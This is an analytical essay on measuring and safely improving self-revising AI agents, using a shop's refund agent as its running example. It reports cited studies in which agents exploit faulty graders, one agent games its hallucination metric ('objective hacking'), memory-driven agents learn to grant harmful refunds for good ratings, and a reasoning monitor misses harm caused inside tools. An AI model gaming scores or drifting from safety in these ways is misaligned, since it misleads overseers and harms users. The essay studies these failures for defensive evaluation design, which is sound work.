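Zeng and colleagues studied the same problem in methods that improve agents automatically. Typically, a language model proposes new instructions, skills, memory notes or harness code, a test scores the changed agent, and a rule keeps the version with the higher score. The model itself stays fixed. They hypothesized that such loops stall because noisy tests can't identify the good proposals, not because the proposals are bad. They examined seven methods, six models and four benchmarks in 1,030 independent runs, and tested most of the resulting agents 8 or 16 times.

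They first asked whether anyone could tell which method is best. Nine papers that introduced such methods reported 171 results, in which the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of uncertainty. By the usual sample-size formula, confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take 23 runs of each method. Someone who ran four methods once each would pick the best 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

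To find out whether good proposals exist, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills based on 10 Terminal-Bench tasks, and tried each skill 16 times on 10 other tasks. On average, 49.2% of attempts succeeded. They estimated that choosing the best skill for each task would raise this to 61.8%. Most of that rise is luck, because the same calculation would have given 58.4% if all 100 skills had been equally good. Real differences between skills account for about 3.4 points. The best single skill scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, but with only 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills might have done about as well.

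The researchers used a second set of 100 skills to test whether a selection rule could find the better ones. They applied each rule to one attempt per skill on a task and used the remaining attempts to determine which skills were better. Choosing by test result picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the transcripts did so between 45.4% and 49.0% of the time.

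These numbers are less surprising than they seem. When each skill gets one pass-or-fail attempt and a coin toss breaks ties, the chance of choosing the better skill is ½ plus half the difference in their success rates. Even a ten-point difference gives only 55%. The experiment therefore shows that a single attempt reveals little about which skill is better. It doesn't show that selection would fail with more attempts.

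About 70% of the skills in this second set, give or take 14 percentage points, were at least as good as no skill. Six of the 11 test tasks had also supplied material for writing the skills, which probably raised that figure. A team whose proposals were this good could improve its agent even by guessing which ones to adopt.

Zeng and colleagues found no real gain when they re-measured every version of an agent that two improvement methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, had produced on 18 tasks. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, which used one attempt per task, but with eight attempts per task the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. One extra success on 18 tasks adds 5.6 points, so the apparent improvement amounted to fewer than two extra successes. A version with a lucky score became the baseline, and only a version with a luckier score could replace it.

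The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that changed only the measurement. The researchers ran SkillOpt-Lite with each decision based on the average of 16 attempts per task instead of a single attempt. The final agents' average score on separate tests rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The researchers give no uncertainty interval for either difference, and each decision took 16 times as many attempts.

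### Large gains from faulty graders

Some published gains, at 10 to 40 points, are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks. They looked for the instruction most responsible for each gain, a sentence or short rule, and added only that to the original agent. Where the reported gain exceeded 3 points, the addition reproduced a median of 90% of it.

On SpreadsheetBench, the added sentence was an instruction to write numbers into cells instead of formulas. The released grader read every formula as an empty cell, so an agent that used formulas correctly got no credit. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of 177 multiple-choice questions included the option that a stronger result could be proved, and it was correct all 85 times. After the researchers repaired the graders that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

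A few gains survived. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, GEPA kept 5.5 to 7.6 points because it had led the agent to find more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the audit found no shortcut, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original harness showed the agent only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that setting.

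A loop with a noisy test can therefore find a large enough real improvement. It can just as easily exploit a fault in the grader, because both raise the score.

### Other explanations for the missing gains

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that automatic improvements to a harness did not carry over to new tasks. They let a program revise the harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. When the models had no test results and had to judge their own attempts, revising the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

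But Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of progress. A harness may have little to add on Terminal-Bench, since a capable model needs only a command line for most of the tasks it can solve. They did find a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5, on the same budget, with one it could revise as it played. Those games offered both better feedback and more room for improvement, so the result fits either explanation. The real difference among Zeng and colleagues' skills was 3.4 points, which also suggests that there was little room for improvement on Terminal-Bench.

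Measuring the wrong thing can stall progress too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. On a set of web-browsing tasks in their usual order, which happens to start with easy ones, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a statistically insignificant gain. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the note-taking agents' scores also varied more between runs than those of an agent that took no notes.

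Ye and colleagues gave the agents the correct result of every task, so faulty grades can't explain the decline. But no one tested whether a note helped before the agent relied on it, and some notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use. A shop could likewise grade every refund correctly and still not know whether last week's change to the instructions helped.

The evidence for the Resolution Hypothesis has limits, because the experiments on individual proposals all used Terminal-Bench and none of the methods retrained the model. Zeng and colleagues point out that similar loops have steadily improved ordinary programs, such as code for graphics chips, where a computer can score each version with far less noise. Their hypothesis would predict this, although they didn't test that prediction.

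### Judgment and daily use

Early versions of Claude Code improved quickly without a formal test suite. Its developers relied on feedback from colleagues and users, then added evaluations, first for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits and later for harder ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic concedes that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, daily use and intuition, and that formal evaluation may seem like a burden at that stage. In its experience, this approach stops working once the agent is in live use and growing.

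This refutes the argument only if "measurement" means a test suite. A developer who uses an agent all day is running trials, even if she never writes down the results, and those trials are enough to detect large effects. If she tries ten conversations with each version and the success rate has risen from 40% to 80%, she will prefer the better version about 98% of the time. If it has risen from 80% to 82%, she will prefer the better version about 55% of the time. Ten conversations also have only a 5% chance of revealing a privacy leak that occurs in one conversation out of 200.

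Informal judgment works best while an agent is bad enough for improvements to be obvious. It works less well for the small changes that make up most of the later work, and hardly at all for rare failures. But it can catch problems no test covers, as when OpenAI's testers felt something was off about the flattering model.

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, called it a myth that people can't manage what they can't measure. He relied on measurement himself, using statistics to separate real changes in a process from ordinary variation, but managers have to make many decisions without a number to guide them. The head of refunds, for example, can decide that staff should apologize for a mistake without running a controlled trial. The claim about agents is narrower than the maxim Deming criticized, because it concerns whether a long series of changes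 makes an agent better, which people can easily misjudge without noticing.

### Protection that does not depend on measurement

The first step of the argument is false for some changes, because they are safe by design. Anyone who reads the payment tool's code can see that a $500 cap rejects larger amounts, and an ordinary software test can confirm it. If the shop removes the payment tool, the agent can't pay a wrong refund.

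The guarantee covers only the harm that the change rules out. An agent with a $500 cap might split a large refund into several payments. An agent without a payment tool has to hand every refund to staff. By the shop's formula, that costs $5.50 per case, which is more than having no agent would cost. The shop can know in advance that removing the tool prevents wrong payments, but it needs evidence to decide whether the agent is better overall.

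Limiting how many customers use a new version, and for how long, also reduces harm without measurement. Suppose the shop gives a new version to 1% of customers for a week and then automatically returns to the old one. About 23 customers would deal with it. If it paid all of them a wrong refund, at the average of $60 each, the shop would lose about $1,400. The shop can accept that risk without knowing how good the version is.

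But if the shop always goes back to the earlier version, the agent never improves, and the shop needs a reason to keep one version over another. Reversal also works only for harm that someone can undo. The shop can correct a customer's account, but it can't undo the disclosure of her address to a stranger. Even a change that is easy to reverse will stay in place if nobody notices the damage it did.

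The builders also cannot avoid the problem by leaving the agent unchanged, because the provider will eventually retire the model and the returns policy will change regardless.

### When the score rises and something else declines

Measurement brings its own danger, usually called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

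*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four could affect the refund agent:

| Variant | What goes wrong | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The best of 20 equally good rewordings looks better than it is |
| Extremal | A relationship fails outside its usual range | Shorter replies please customers until they are too short to explain a refusal |
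| Causal | Raising the measure leaves its cause unchanged | The agent asks everyone for five stars, and the service stays the same |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure | Customers learn that threatening a bad rating gets them a refund |

An unmeasured quality can decline even if nobody games the metrics. Suppose each proposed change raises or lowers the success rate by one point, and does the same to a privacy score that nobody tracks. The team judges the success rate perfectly, so it keeps about ten of 20 proposals and gains about ten points. If the two qualities are unrelated, privacy drifts with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the same as if the team had picked ten changes at random. If 60% of the changes that raise the success rate also reduce privacy, the privacy score falls by 2 points on average, and it falls faster as the team gets better at finding changes that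 raise the success rate.

*A Vocabulary* also cites a proof that an agent optimizing a limited set of measures must put too little effort into the qualities those measures leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that not every substitute measure becomes harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always make the real result worse. A team therefore needs to check a measure under the same optimization pressure it will be subject to in use. Customer ratings may have been a good guide to service while staff handled refunds, but become a poor one once an agent learns from them.

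*Darwin Godel Machine* reports a case in which its measure of tool-use hallucination failed. The measure scored versions of the agent on how well they avoided this error, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never used. One version scored highly without solving the problem. Another made real progress, starting with better records of tool use, but got a lower score of 1.67. The paper calls such failures objective hacking, and they were more common when the agent could see the code that checked it. Builders who let an agent revise itself should therefore keep the graders out of its reach.

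### Agents that become less safe as they improve

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings it received. It behaved safely for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed, though the exact timing is uncertain because the researchers tested it on only ten requests at a time. A team watching the ratings would have had no reason to worry.

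They also gave leading models of the time a memory of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, models such as GPT-5 chose an action that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the memory, none did. The researchers wrote the remembered cases themselves, so the experiment shows that models can learn to do this but not how often they would in practice.

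Safety also declined when agents were tuned for coding tasks unrelated to safety. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it learned from its own attempts to repair software, and 54.4% afterward. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the drop in refusals. In another experiment, a program tuned an agent's workflow to score better on coding problems. Under the chosen workflow, the agent wrote three answers and picked one, often the most detailed, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

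Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

Later studies found similar losses. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning. Every experience in memory came from a harmless task, but attacks succeeded much more often after the first few steps, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

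*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise themselves with copies that could not. On 720 later tests, revision raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The revised agents failed on safety in 43.9% of the tests, while the unrevised copies had no safety failures. One agent had written itself a tool that removed private details only when asked, instead of by default.

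The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the typical effect, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the revised agent would fail and the unrevised one would pass. A fairer comparison uses all the candidate tests from that search, though these still favored difficult cases. The revised agents failed 32% of the time and the unrevised agents 24%.

Researchers found these losses because they measured safety separately from success. Das and colleagues let the agents see whether they had completed a task but never showed them their safety scores. A shop whose agent learns from experience likewise needs a fixed set of privacy and fraud tests, run after every revision, whose results the agent never sees. Otherwise the agent may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

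Das and colleagues also tried a program that monitors the agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It missed more harmful outputs when the fault was inside a tool, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

### How to word the claim

"An agent that cannot be measured cannot be safely improved" is too strong. Teams have improved agents by using them and noticing what went wrong, and some changes are safe because of how they work. A version that fits the evidence is longer:

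*A team cannot keep changing an agent and know, at a risk it has accepted in advance, that the agent is getting better, unless it has one of two things for every property it cares about: evidence precise enough to reveal the losses it would not accept, or a limit that holds whatever the agent does.*

The word "know" matters because an agent may well improve without measurement, by luck or because most proposals happen to be good. "Evidence" includes a clerk's reading of 30 transcripts if the loss is large enough for her to notice. "Every property" is needed because the self-improving agents got worse in ways nobody measured while their measured performance improved.

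The shop uses 2,000 trials for each comparison of success rates, and its payment tool limits a single refund to $500. Privacy is partly covered by both tests and tool limits, since the suite includes callers who shouldn't get an answer and the lookup tool requires the name of the item. A property that nobody has thought of has neither, so only the gradual release and the staff's random reviews can reveal a loss.
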